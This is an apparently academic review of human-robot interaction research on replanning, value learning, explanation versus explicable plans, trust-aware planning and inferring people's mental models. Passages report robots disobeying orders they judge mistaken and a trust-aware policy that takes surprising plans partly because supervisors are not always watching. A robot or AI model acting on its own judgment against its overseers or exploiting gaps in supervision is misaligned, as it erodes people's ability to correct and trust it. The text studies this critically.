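In *Intent-based Robotic Path-Replanning*, Shaikh and Goodrich (2019) give a robot that travels among enemies the ability to refuse. When conditions change, the robot computes a new path, stops, and asks whether to switch to it or stay on the current one.

The person first gives the robot an intent, which consists of three weights, for speed, stealth and safety, that add up to 1. For each possible path, the robot computes a cost for each objective. The speed cost is the path's length. The stealth cost depends on how close the robot comes to enemies and how visible it is to them, and the safety cost rises as the robot passes closer to obstacles. The robot then converts each cost, c, into a payoff between 0 and 1:

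payoff = (highest cost − c) ÷ (highest cost − lowest cost)

The highest and lowest costs are those among the paths under consideration. Each path now has a vector of three payoffs, O, which the robot compares with the intent vector, h, using cosine similarity:

match = (h · O) ÷ (|h| × |O|)

The match is 1 when the payoffs are in the same proportions as the weights. The robot excludes any path that another path beats on every objective, then chooses the remaining path with the best match.

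Suppose a person mainly wants the robot to stay hidden. The robot picks a path of ten steps, each with a stealth cost of 1, for a total of 10. If total stealth costs range from 6 to 46, the path's stealth payoff is (46 − 10) ÷ (46 − 6), or 0.9. After four steps, an enemy moves close to the rest of the path, and each of the six remaining steps now costs 5. The robot keeps the costs of the steps it has taken and updates the others, so the total becomes 4 × 1 + 6 × 5 = 34. If the range stays the same, the stealth payoff drops to (46 − 34) ÷ 40, or 0.3.

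| | Speed | Stealth | Safety | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's weights | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | |
| Path at the start | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.000 |
| Same path after the enemy moves | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.870 |
| Detour from the fourth step | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.998 |

The path has not changed, but it now suits someone who cares equally about all three objectives. The detour is slower but restores the match.

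Cosine similarity compares only proportions, which can mislead the robot. If all three payoffs halved, the similarity would still be 1 and the robot would not ask. If the original path became faster without getting worse in any other way, the similarity would fall.

Shaikh and Goodrich compared having the robot ask the person at regular intervals, when the current path no longer matched the intent, and when the new path was a different kind of route. Two routes differ in kind if one can't be gradually bent into the other, for example because they pass an obstacle on opposite sides.

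Fifty online participants saw three still images for each trigger, showing the robot, the enemies, the current path and the proposed one. They rated how satisfied they were that the robot had asked, and how likely they would be to recommend switching. Both scales ran from 1 (most favourable) to 5 (least favourable).

| When the robot asks | Satisfaction with being asked | Likelihood of recommending the switch |
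|---|---|---|
| At regular intervals | 2.93 | 2.82 |
| When the match is lost | 2.07 | 1.95 |
| When the new path is a different kind of route | 1.86 | 1.77 |

These figures average the results for the three images. (The paper gives 1.82 as the overall average for loss of match, but its results for the individual images average 2.01.) Participants rated both event-based triggers significantly better than regular intervals, and the two did not differ significantly.

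Each trigger had only three images, so the ratings depend partly on which moments the researchers chose. One of the regular checks scored 2.04 for satisfaction, better than two of the three alerts about a lost match. Participants had no other work for the robot to interrupt, so the survey probably underestimates how disruptive unnecessary questions would be.

A refusal is also hard to interpret, because the person may have changed priorities or know something about the enemy that the robot does not. In this framework, the person's answer determines which path the robot takes but does not change the weights.

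### Learning what the person values

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes robots that learned from refusals. Each participant in an online game commanded three robot scouts looking for a safe route across an unknown map. The scouts could also save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore, or collect resources. Only the participant knew how much each of these four goals counted, and the scouts began by weighting them equally.

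In each round, every scout proposed a move and the participant accepted or rejected it. If the participant accepted a trip to a suspicious device, the scouts gave more weight to investigating devices. They also assumed that the participant was trying to teach them. Three proposals allow eight combinations of answers, and the scouts assumed the participant had chosen the one that would bring their estimate closest to the truth.

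Yuan and colleagues worried that the scouts would look unreliable if they made the most informative proposals, which are usually the ones they are least sure about. So the scouts proposed whatever seemed best by their current estimate, which also let participants see what the scouts had misunderstood.

The analysis covered 135 students in three equal groups. One group saw only the proposals. Another also read a sentence about each proposal's main benefit, and the third read a fuller account of its benefits and drawbacks.

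| | No explanation | Brief | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the scouts' ranking of the goals and the true ranking (1 is perfect, 0 is no relation) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Rounds of feedback | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Playing time in minutes | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

All the scouts learned in the same way, so the improvement presumably came from people giving more useful feedback when they knew why a scout had proposed something. Brief and full explanations did not differ significantly on this measure, although full explanations helped participants work out what the scouts believed about the goals. A brief explanation therefore brought most of the benefit to the scouts' learning and took less than two extra minutes, while a full one took almost ten minutes more.

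Trust did not differ between the groups, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make disastrous mistakes. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), however, concludes that a robot that adapts its values to match the person's earns more trust when the risk is high.

Alignment in the scout game was mutual only in a limited sense. The scouts learned the participant's values, and the participant learned what the scouts had understood. But the experimenters had assigned those values and treated them as correct, so nothing the scouts discovered could show that the participant was wrong.

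### Finding the disputed fact

Besch and colleagues deal with disagreements about facts. Their wheelchair-mounted robot arm does not need a full model of what its user believes. It waits for a question, such as why it cannot grasp an apple. A language model then picks out the action and the object and checks them against the robot's records:

1. Does the robot's database include this kind of object? If not, the robot says that it doesn't know the object.
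2. Can the robot already do what the user wants? If so, it says so.
3. Has the robot located the object in the current scene? If not, it says that the object is missing from its model.
4. Does an unmet condition block the action? If so, the robot names the condition. If not, it concludes that it has never learned the action.

The user can accept the explanation or object to it. If the user says that a drawer the robot lists as open is closed, for example, the robot corrects its record. If the user says that the robot has missed an object, the robot uses a model that can interpret images to search the camera picture, and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If the search finds nothing, or if moving does not help, the robot adds the object anyway and asks the user to steer the arm towards it. Users cannot use this process to fill gaps in the robot's general knowledge, such as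 a skill it has never learned.

The researchers first tried the system on the real robot, which answered all their questions correctly. They then ran 40 prepared situations three times each on a digital copy.

| Task | Situations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explain whether an object is in the robot's model | 13 | 100% |
| Explain which condition is unmet | 11 | 78.8% |
| Suggest how to recover a missing object | 16 | 78.1% |

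Mistakes about unmet conditions seemed to come mainly from odd labels. The robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misinterpreted as a bag. Adding a dictionary of such terms raised accuracy on this task to 92.4%. A model given the camera image but not the robot's records did considerably worse on all three tasks, so a general-purpose model could not just guess the explanations.

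The language model was small, and a stronger one might do better. The model also helped grade its own answers, though its grades closely matched one researcher's. No users took part, so the tests do not show whether people would find the explanations helpful or know when to object.

In the framework of Moorman and colleagues, the robot can also start the exchange. When the robot sees a person do something it did not predict, it describes what it expected and what it saw, and asks for clarification. The framework uses a language model to determine from the answer whether the robot or the person is missing a fact. The robot either updates its own model or tells the person the fact, then asks the person to repeat the point back.

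They propose testing this with people and robots who organise a dinner party together, but report no results. In the study, both sides would start with correct but incomplete information, so combining what they know would give the full truth. Combining the two sides' beliefs would not work on the rescue map, where they contradict each other.

### The cost of asking

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, include the person's effort in the robot's plan. Their system, MICoBot, lets a person and a robot discuss who should do each step of a household task, and either can propose, accept or refuse. For each step, the robot compares its own expected time, including the risk of failure, with

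cost of giving the step to the person = (α ÷ p) × the person's expected time

where α is how much a second of the person's effort counts compared with a second of the robot's, and p is the estimated chance that the person will agree. If a step would take the person 20 seconds, α is 2 and p is 0.5, the cost is 80. The robot does the step itself if it expects to take less than 80 seconds. Someone who often refuses will have a lower p, so the robot will ask for less help.

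Eighteen people each worked on one of three tasks, once with MICoBot and once with a system that relied on a language model alone. They completed 78% of the tasks with MICoBot and 28% with the other system. They also performed more of the steps themselves with MICoBot, 40% compared with 18% with the other system. The other system often failed because it accepted requests it could not carry out, which suggests that robots need to be able to refuse too.

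### When the correction is wrong

People's corrections can also make a robot worse. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) asked 12 people to teach a robot arm to carry a mug by moving the arm by hand. The robot already had some demonstrations, but they neglected one objective, such as keeping away from a laptop. Before adding their own demonstrations, participants received no guidance, watched the robot's current best attempt, or were told which objective it was unsure about.

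The new demonstrations slightly worsened what the robot learned in the first two cases, by 0.018 and 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the robot named the objective, its performance improved by 0.021. Because it had told people what to focus on, it could weight their demonstrations mainly as evidence about that objective. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations also made its performance slightly worse.

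Naming the objective did not reduce the participants' workload, and they were divided over which method they preferred. The robot in the study always named the right objective, so the results do not show what happens when it names the wrong one.

Spoken corrections are easier to give, but the robot has to work out how broadly they apply. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), someone tells a robot not to spill coffee on their laptop. A language model adds the laptop to the things the robot should avoid, extends this to all electronics, and removes a bowl as irrelevant. The system consistently earned higher rewards than other methods of editing what a robot takes into account. But it assumes that the person is right, and it can introduce a new mistake by removing something the person cares about but did not mention.

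### Who decides which model is right

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used mathematics and simulations to study whether a robot should follow every order. They assume that people know what they want but sometimes give orders that do not serve it. Under this assumption, a robot that infers people's preferences from their orders can do better on average than one that obeys every order literally, and in the long run the advantage is greater with people who make more mistakes.

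This result depends on the robot having a good model of the person. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than if it had obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of obedience. They also suggest checking how the robot responds to its first order. A robot that uses one standard method of inferring preferences should almost always follow that order, so if it would refuse, its model is probably missing something.

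That is a good reason to give people the final say over goals, but it does not settle disputes about facts. Luebbers suggests shifting authority to whichever side is likely to make the better decision at the time. A robot with low confidence might ask for advice or hand over control completely.

If the rescue commander could overwrite the robot's newer record of the path from P2 to P3, the robot would clear the rubble between P5 and P6 unnecessarily. But when a wheelchair user can see a mug that the robot's camera has missed, the user has better evidence, and a rule that always favoured the robot would leave them without a drink. Besch and colleagues have the robot check the camera image first but let the user overrule it. Letting the user overrule the robot is reasonable when a mistake would probably result in a failed grasp, but riskier when a false report could send the robot into a fire.

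## When to change the plan and when to explain it

Even when a robot's facts are correct and undisputed, it still has to choose how to deal with a mismatch. It can follow the plan the person expects, which usually takes the robot more time or energy, or follow its own best plan and explain it, which takes up the person's attention. Supporters of explicable behaviour and supporters of explanation disagree mainly about which of these burdens to accept, although some researchers have worked on both.

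With recommendations, the person has to either walk the longer path or read the explanation. Both take the person's own time and effort, which makes them easier to compare. In the MARS mine search, people took about nine seconds over each move, so an explanation that took ten seconds to read would be worthwhile if it saved two moves.

### A single measure of cost

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, describe a planner that weighs the two costs against each other. It looks for the plan and explanation that minimise

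number of facts explained + α × extra cost of the plan to the robot

where the extra cost is the difference from the robot's best plan. The chosen plan must also be optimal in the person's model once they have heard the explanation. With α at zero, the planner picks the plan that needs the fewest facts. With a large enough α, it picks the robot's best plan. If several plans are equally good, it picks the one that is quickest to explain, whereas ordinary model reconciliation explains whichever plan the robot has already chosen.

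The planner can also mix the two strategies. For example, a robot that has just received a software update could explain some of its new abilities and do the rest of its work in the old way, so that its users learn about the changes gradually.

The book by Sreedharan and colleagues gives a more general objective, which allows some surprise to remain:

α × C(π) + β × C(ε) + γ × S

Here C(π) is the cost of the plan to the robot, C(ε) is the cost of the explanation, and S is a penalty for whatever still surprises the person afterwards. Designers set the three weights. Ideally, C(ε) includes both the robot's effort in sending the explanation and the person's effort in understanding it. The 2017 paper, however, counts only the robot's costs, and a 2019 version, *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, uses the number of facts as a proxy for both kinds of effort.

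### Costs on the rescue map

Suppose the robot's best plan on the rescue map, through P2, costs 10 and requires explaining two facts. The more familiar plan, which clears the rubble between P5 and P6, costs 16. It would still surprise the commander, who thinks the way through P16 is open, and that surprise counts as 1. These numbers are illustrative, and all three weights are 1.

| | Plan cost | Facts explained | Surprise | Total at 2 per fact | Total at 4 per fact |
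|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan, both facts explained | 10 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| Familiar plan, nothing explained | 16 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 17 |
| Familiar plan, P16 to P17 explained | 16 | 1 | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| Best plan, only P2 to P3 explained | 10 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 15 |

The first two rows are the pure strategies. Explaining has the lower total at 2 per fact (14 against 17), and the familiar plan has the lower total at 4 per fact (17 against 18). They tie at 3.5 per fact.

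The last row beats both of them, even though the commander may still wonder why the robot does not go through P16. If the penalty for that remaining surprise is only 1, explaining the second fact is not worth a penalty of 2, let alone 4. More generally, a fact is worth explaining if doing so reduces the penalty for surprise by more than the penalty for the explanation. But this result depends on the penalty for surprise, which has no natural unit. If designers rule out any remaining surprise, only the first and third rows qualify, and explaining both facts is better unless the penalty for explaining each one is more than 6.

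Chakraborti and colleagues report averages from the mock rescue task in which 27 people played the commander. The robot's best plans had a cost of 5.5 and required explaining 2.5 facts. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and required explaining one fact, while the plans people expected had a cost of 16 and required no explanation. By these averages, the best plan has the lowest total cost if explaining each fact adds less than 2, the compromise if it adds between 2 and 7.5, and the expected plan if it adds more. These thresholds are rough because the averages cover different sets of maps.

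Participants were about as likely to ask for an explanation of a compromise plan as of the robot's best plan, since both looked suboptimal on their map. So a compromise may shorten explanations without reducing how often people want them. This comparison comes from only two maps, with 12 responses to compromise plans. Participants also seemed to fall into two groups, one much keener on explanations than the other, so Chakraborti and colleagues suggest learning α separately for each user.

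### Searching for moves and messages together

Both versions of that planner search through possible changes to the person's model, as model reconciliation does. Expectation-aware planning, which Sreedharan and colleagues introduced in 2019 and took up again in *Planning with mental models* (2024), instead treats explanations as actions, so that an ordinary planner can choose moves and messages in a single search:

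1. The planner keeps separate copies of every fact for the robot and the person, as in the method for redesigning environments.
2. It adds an explanatory action for each possible correction. These actions have costs of their own and change only the person's side.
3. The robot can take an action only if its own model allows it and the person also believes it is possible.
4. When a plan reaches the goal, the planner checks whether the moves in it are optimal in the person's updated model. If they are not, it continues searching.

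Without the last step, the planner would explain only that P2 to P3 is clear, as in the lowest-cost row of the table. If the total cost of all the explanatory actions is no more than the difference in cost between the robot's best and second-best plans, the robot always keeps its best plan and gives the shortest explanation for it.

Finding a plan that works in both models is formally no harder than ordinary planning. The new method solved 39 of 75 problems from five standard sets, while an approximate version of the older search solved 22.

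The method also lets the robot inform people through its actions. Sreedharan and colleagues set their own costs for the rescue map, with 10 for most actions, 20 for going through the door at P8 and 50 for clearing the rubble. When each message costs 1, the robot takes its best route and explains that the door is unlocked and that the way from P16 to P17 is blocked. When each message costs 100, it goes through the door instead. The commander, who thought the door was locked, sees it open, so the robot only has to explain the blocked path. The route through the door costs 100 and the best route 80, so the detour is worthwhile if the message it saves costs more than 20.

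When the researchers penalized surprise instead of requiring the plan to look optimal, the robot took the same detour and gave no explanation. But opening the door informs the commander only if they are watching. Someone who reads the plan in advance would still need to be told that the door is unlocked.

### Repeated work

These comparisons all cover a single trip. If the commander remembers an explanation, the robot needs to give it only once, but a robot that keeps to the familiar plan is less efficient on every trip. At 4 per explained fact, the familiar plan has the lower total on the first trip, 17 against 18 for the best plan with its explanation. If the robot repeats the trip and nothing in the building has changed, the best plan adds only 10, while the familiar plan adds another 17. Over two trips, explaining has the lower total, 28 against 34.

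The robot might eventually need neither strategy, if the person trusts it enough to leave it alone. Zahedi and Sreedharan (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, model a supervisor whose trust is at one of several levels. At level i, the supervisor watches the robot with probability ω(i), which falls as trust rises. For each task, the robot chooses between plans that are perfectly explicable, either from the start or after an explanation, and plans that are cheaper but more surprising. Its choice affects trust as follows:

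- After a perfectly explicable plan, trust rises by one level, unless it is already at the top.
- After any other plan, trust rises by one level with probability 1 − ω(i), because a supervisor who did not watch knows only that the robot succeeded.
- If the supervisor watches a surprising plan, trust either stays the same or falls by one level. The more surprising the plan, the more likely trust is to fall.

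The expected cost of a plan is

(1 − ω(i)) × cost if nobody watches + ω(i) × cost if the supervisor watches

A supervisor who sees a surprising plan may stop it, so the second cost includes the wasted steps and a penalty for leaving the task unfinished. The robot then computes the policy with the lowest total cost over time, giving later tasks less weight.

In most of the settings that Zahedi and Sreedharan tried with four levels of trust, the resulting policy was for the robot to behave as expected at the two lower levels and follow its own best plan at the two higher ones. In a simulation of a Mars rover whose best plans looked impossible to the supervisor, the rover followed its own best plan only at the highest level. Starting from the lowest level of trust, the expected cost of this policy was 179, compared with 416 for always behaving as expected.

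The model assumes that nothing a person learns in one task carries over to the next, so it leaves out the main advantage of explaining in repeated work, which is that the person may remember the explanation.

### The trust-aware study

Zahedi and Sreedharan tested the policy on 79 people, nearly all of them students, who supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, participants could either watch the robot, with the option to stop it, or earn 100 points by labelling images. They gained 100 points if the robot reached its goal and lost 200 if it failed. Stopping a robot that seemed to be going wrong earned them 50. The participants' map differed from the robot's, so the robot's best plan was never the one they expected.

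One group's robot used the trust-aware policy. The other groups' robots always behaved as expected, always followed their own best plan, or chose between the two at random. After the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 with the trust-aware policy, 0.55 with random choice and 0.39 when the robot always followed its own best plan. Trust grew fastest when the robot always behaved as expected, but not significantly faster than with the trust-aware policy.

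The average cost, which combines the cost of the robot's plans with the minutes people spent watching, was 156 for the trust-aware group and 3,170 when the robot always behaved as expected. One task accounts for most of this gap. In three of the four tasks, the expected plan cost between 8 and 17 and the robot's best plan between 6 and 8. In the fourth, the expected plan cost 500 and the best plan 19. Participants saw the fourth task only when their trust was in the top quarter of the scale, so the robot that won trust fastest also faced it most often. Following the expected plan in that task for six rounds would cost 3,000. The study shows that a trust-aware robot can save effort, but the size of the saving is a poor guide to what it would save on other tasks.

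The researchers also excluded anyone who had watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, because they would have seen too little of its behaviour. This left 28 people in the trust-aware and always-expected groups combined. The exclusion also removed the people who most often left the robot alone, which is the behaviour the policy is meant to encourage.

Using data from the other three groups, Zahedi and Sreedharan estimated that people watched the robot 72% of the time at the lowest level of trust, 64% at the second, 52% at the third and 23% at the highest. The robot can follow surprising plans without losing trust partly because people aren't always watching. If a surprising plan lowers trust whenever someone sees it, it would do so about half the time at the third level but less than a quarter of the time at the highest.

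### Whether the trust is warranted

Trust can be too high as well as too low. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people with too little trust underused capable systems, while those with too much relied on systems that might fail. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, define trust as appropriate when

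the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will meet a standard = the robot's actual chance of meeting it

Whether a supervisor's trust in a robot is appropriate depends on what counts as doing well. Suppose a supervisor has seen a robot take the expected route five times and gives it a 95% chance of doing well on the sixth trip, but the robot is about to take a different route. If doing well means reaching the goal, and the robot's own best plan succeeds 95% of the time, the supervisor's trust is appropriate. If it means keeping to the expected route, perhaps because a colleague is working nearby, the actual chance is zero.

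Even when the estimate is right, the supervisor has little evidence for it. The five trips showed that the robot could follow the expected route, but not that its own plans were sound. In the trust-aware model, trust rises when the robot does what people expect and may fall when they see it do something else, even though both plans work. Warranted trust should instead rise and fall with the robot's reliability. The policy is safe only under Zahedi and Sreedharan's assumption that the robot's model is correct. They acknowledge that a robot whose model might be wrong should allow for the chance that it will fail while nobody is watching, and should not try to win complete trust.

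People seem to care about more than familiarity. In an experiment by Zahedi and colleagues with 123 people, some participants watched a robot put a purple block in a bowl. The robot ignored a purple block within easy reach and unstacked two red blocks to get another. These participants had been told to expect the easiest method, yet their trust rose after they saw the robot succeed. Their opinion of its competence improved substantially, though their opinion of how it worked barely changed.

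This result seems to conflict with the low trust in the robot that always followed its own best plan. The results may differ because the blocks task was only done inefficiently, whereas three of the four best plans in the trust-aware study looked impossible on the participants' map. People may more readily forgive a strange route that they can see will work than one that seems to pass through a wall. If so, explanations matter most when a plan looks impossible.

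People may lose trust in a robot that departs from their expectations, even if they trusted it highly before. In the firefighting game in *When Robots Say No*, 38 people rated their trust at about 8 out of 10 before the robot declined to help. Trust then fell to between 4 and 5 whether or not the robot gave its reason, but by the end it had recovered to 7.9 with a reason and only 6.2 without. A trust-aware robot that stops explaining once trust is high would therefore regain less trust after a refusal.

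Explanations, like familiar behaviour, can help build trust early on. Rosenthal and Carter (2021) tested whether explaining a robot's expected behaviour affected supervisors' trust, measured partly by their willingness to get on with their own task while the robot worked. They found that explanations can help counteract the effect of a robot's novelty.

### Choosing a strategy for a particular task

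A designer first needs to measure the burden of following the expected plan and the burden of explaining a different one in the same unit. Simulations can show how much longer the expected plan takes. An experiment could give people a second job and measure how much less of it they finish when the robot explains itself. The designer also needs to know how often an explained fact will matter again before it goes out of date. The case for explaining, rather than following the expected plan, is stronger when the detour is longer, the supervisor is less busy and the building changes less often.

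These costs do not show which strategy produces warranted trust. Zahedi and Sreedharan leave open whether people care if they expected a plan from the start or understood it only after an explanation, and their model treats the two alike. An experiment could randomly assign people to a robot that behaves as expected or one that explains its own best plans, then have both robots do something unexpected without explaining it. Half of these unexpected plans would be sound, and half would rest on an error, such as a blocked path that the robot had recorded as clear. If people who had heard explanations stopped more of the bad plans and fewer of the good ones, explaining would be worth more than a comparison of immediate costs suggests. If both groups did equally well, the designer could choose the lower-cost strategy.

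## Whether a robot can know what a person expects

Most of the methods, including planners that weigh a detour against an explanation, need information about what the person expects. Designers usually assume the robot already has this information, or they program it in themselves.

The simplest way for a robot to estimate which path a person expects is to assume it is the one the robot last recommended, as the timing rule of Luebbers and colleagues does. This needs no extra sensing and is reasonable when the person has accepted that recommendation and learned nothing since, but it fails when the person has information of their own.

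Suppose an arrow has been leading someone three cells east, and the person sees that a fallen wall blocks the way. They now expect the arrow to lead three cells west. The table compares the rule's estimate of T, the distance between the recommended and expected paths, with the true distance. It uses the same discount (0.8) and cost (2) as before and assumes the expected rewards are equal, so only T matters.

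| What the arrow does | T from the last recommendation | T from the path the person expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns west | 3.90 | 0 | The robot explains a turn that the person expected |
| Stays east, because the drone has found a gap in the wall | 0 | 3.90 | The robot stays silent and the person is surprised |

The second error is more serious, because the person may conclude that the drone has missed the wall. The stand-in also fails when the person never adopted the last recommendation. In the MARS study, people who saw only arrows did not follow about one in six recommended moves.

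### Measuring a person's model

The most direct way to measure someone's model of a robot is to ask them questions about its behaviour and mark the answers. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dynamics of Mental Models* with 31 nurses and nursing assistants over five weeks, while a robot patrolled patients' rooms in a care centre and alerted staff to hazards such as a patient on the floor. Staff answered six multiple-choice questions about how the robot worked and what it would do, for example if it found a closed door that should have been open, and rated how sure they were of each answer. Nineteen people answered both before and after a tutorial.

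| | Before the tutorial | After the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on topics it covered | 13% | 42% |
| Confidence on those topics (0 to 1) | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Correct answers on topics it did not cover | 24% | 30% |
| Confidence on those topics (0 to 1) | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Each question had five options, so guessing would get about 20% right. The tutorial made people more confident even about topics it didn't cover, but the small rise in correct answers on those topics could easily be due to chance.

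Over the following weeks, people who spent longer logged in to the robot's app also felt surer of their answers. But they gave fewer correct answers on points that their experience could not have taught them (a correlation of −0.40). Gebellí and colleagues suggest that the robot sometimes behaved counterintuitively and that nothing corrected people's guesses. The correlations are less certain than they look because they were calculated as if the 67 questionnaires were independent, although at most 31 people filled them in. Still, a robot would probably learn little from asking "Do you understand?" and would do better to ask what the person thinks it will do next.

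When the robot's plan is a path, people can draw the route they expect, and software can compare it with the planned one. *Evaluating path planning in human-robot teams* (Perelman, Mueller and Schaefer, 2017) describes a tool for this called ALCAMP (Algorithm for finding the Least Cost Areal Mapping between Paths). It pairs points and segments on one path with those on the other, in order from start to finish, and finds the pairing that leaves the smallest total area between the paths. Dividing this area by the average length of the paths gives their average distance apart.

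Unlike T, this measure depends on order, so two routes that circle the same block in opposite directions would be far apart.

A drawn route shows that two models differ but not why. If the rescue commander drew the route through P7, the robot could not tell whether the commander thought the way from P2 to P3 was blocked or merely longer. It would also learn nothing about the door at P8, which is on neither route.

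Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, measured mismatch from what people said they were trying to teach. Online participants taught a virtual robot the concepts it needed for a puzzle like Sudoku, with tokens of different shapes, colours and sizes instead of digits. In each lesson, they showed the robot three tokens and typed their aim in up to ten words. The robot learned only from the tokens. A language model matched the typed aim to a list of concepts, and the program computed

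mismatch = 1 − (concepts both intended and learned ÷ concepts learned)

The score is 0 if the participant intended everything the robot learned, and 1 if they intended none of it. The score is also 1 if the robot learned nothing from the lesson.

The formula misses one kind of failure. Suppose a teacher wants to convey both "different shapes" and "different colours" but includes two circles, so the robot learns only about colours. The teacher intended the one concept that the robot learned, so the mismatch is 0. (The paper gives this example a score of 0.5, which is what dividing by the number of intended concepts would produce.)

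The 150 participants were in three groups of 50. For teaching, the group whose feedback used the mismatch score averaged 10.5 out of 13, the group told only whether the robot had learned something averaged 9.5, and the group that received neither kind of feedback averaged 8.9. The difference between the first two groups only just reached significance in a one-sided test.

Participants who received the mismatch feedback improved their teaching but did not feel that they understood the robot better. They rated the correctness of their own mental model at 2.1 out of 5, slightly below the other groups. In the care centre, by contrast, people's sense of understanding rose without their knowledge improving.

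### Inferring beliefs during the task

Answering questions, drawing routes and typing aims all take people away from their work. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, tried to infer a person's beliefs from what the person could have seen. Their robot keeps two maps of the objects in a home. One records where the robot has found them, and the other estimates where the person thinks they are. The robot updates the maps as follows:

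1. It detects objects with its camera and updates its own map.
2. When it sees the person, it estimates their position and which way their body is facing.
3. It uses a route-finding algorithm to fill in the path they probably took since it last saw them.
4. It works out which objects on its own map were in the person's view along that path, allowing for walls, and copies their locations to the person's map.

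If the search drone had seen both the fallen wall and the person facing it, the drone could have used this method to infer that the person probably knew about the wall.

Kolb and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where a person returned home after most of the objects had been moved. The person walked through the rooms with the robot following. The robot's estimates of where the person believed the objects to be were off by an average of 0.36 metres. However, the simulated person noticed everything in view and updated their beliefs in the same way as the robot. The test therefore shows that the robot could work out what the person could see, but not how well it would estimate the beliefs of real people, who overlook and forget things.

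A language model then chose which of the person's outdated beliefs were worth mentioning before a task such as cooking. When it considered objects one at a time and reasoned step by step, 77% of its choices were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant objects. When it considered all the objects together, it found 86% of the relevant ones, but only 56% of its choices were relevant.

The method is best suited to a robot that stays near the person. The drone's reward encourages it to fly away from its teammates, so it would often lose sight of them. But a headset that displays arrows at fixed spots on the floor already has to track its wearer's head, so it could supply the information the drone can no longer observe.

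A robot can infer more about a person's beliefs about the world from what they have seen than about their beliefs about the robot. To infer the latter, it needs second-order theory of mind. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, built this into a virtual learner. People taught it a rule for sorting cards into two bins, such as red cards in one and blue in the other, with green cards allowed in either. The cards also varied in shape, number and fill. After each card, the learner displayed a statement about what it had worked out. Teachers had to end the session once they were certain it knew the rule, so they needed an accurate picture of its knowledge.

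Callaghan and colleagues expected people to keep placing typical examples, such as red and blue cards, and to neglect the cards that would exclude a rule about shape. Teachers might also look for signs that the learner had understood and miss signs that it had not. The learner therefore uses several models of the teacher, each of which assumes a different strength for these biases. It gives more weight to the models that correctly predict which cards the teacher places, and uses them to estimate how sure the teacher thinks the learner is about each part of the rule.

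The value of correcting the teacher about one part of the rule is the average, over the possible models, of

p × q × |p − q|

where p is the probability the learner assigns to that part and q is the probability the teacher thinks it assigns. If the learner is 50% sure that the rule is about colour but the teacher thinks it is 90% sure, the value is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.18. When the value exceeds a set threshold, the learner adds a message acknowledging what the teacher seems to want it to know and naming an alternative that is still possible.

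Thirty people each taught three learners. One used the second-order model. The other two could not comment on the teacher's beliefs, so they sometimes gave two ordinary statements instead of one. The first did this whenever the second-order model would have stepped in, and the second did it at random. The comparison separates when the learner speaks up from what it tells the teacher, and both seemed to matter:

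- After a single statement, teachers chose more informative cards with the second-order learner and the learner matched to its timing than with the random one.
- After a pair of statements, they chose more informative cards with the second-order learner than with either of the others.

Teachers also found the second-order learner's feedback more useful. But sessions were not significantly shorter, and many teachers could not tell the learners apart.

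Callaghan and colleagues do not report whether the learner's estimates matched what the teachers thought it knew. In simulations, the learner correctly identified the kind of teacher it faced, but the simulated teachers came from the same set of models it was choosing between. The better teaching is therefore only indirect evidence that the learner's estimates were correct for real people.

People also reveal their beliefs in conversation. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, studied 20 pairs of people, without a robot, who had to find and photograph targets in a video game. One had written descriptions of the targets but could not see far, while the other had strong binoculars but no descriptions. The framework sorts differences between their mental models into four types:

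- A contradiction occurs when one person believes something and the other believes the opposite.
- An omission occurs when one person lacks a belief that the other holds.
- A false belief conflicts with established facts.
- An unsupported belief is one that nothing confirms or refutes.

These types call for different responses. If the rescue robot has found a gas leak but not reported it, it can fix this by telling the commander. If the commander insists there is no leak, the two need to compare their evidence.

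Over four eight-minute rounds, the pairs produced 1,447 discrepancies, most of them omissions. A pair's average over the first three rounds predicted its total in the fourth, with a correlation of 0.56. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz caution that some pairs may simply have more discrepancies in every round. If so, the correlation would still help a robot identify teams that need support, but it would not show that early misunderstandings cause later ones. A language model found the discrepancies, and the researchers checked its results against task performance in only two teams.

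### Where language models go wrong

An earlier test shows that this kind of detection can be unreliable. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, gave three language models the transcripts of six conversations in which a director with an incomplete map guided a searcher through a building. After every utterance, the models recorded what each person believed, wanted and had agreed to do. The researchers compared these records with those of people who had also watched video from the searcher's head camera.

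The models tended to make errors when speakers referred to locations or stumbled over their words. Mistakes about location could matter a great deal for a robot that guides people through a building. If it thinks the searcher is in room 2 when they are in room 3, it will misjudge both what they can see and which directions they need.

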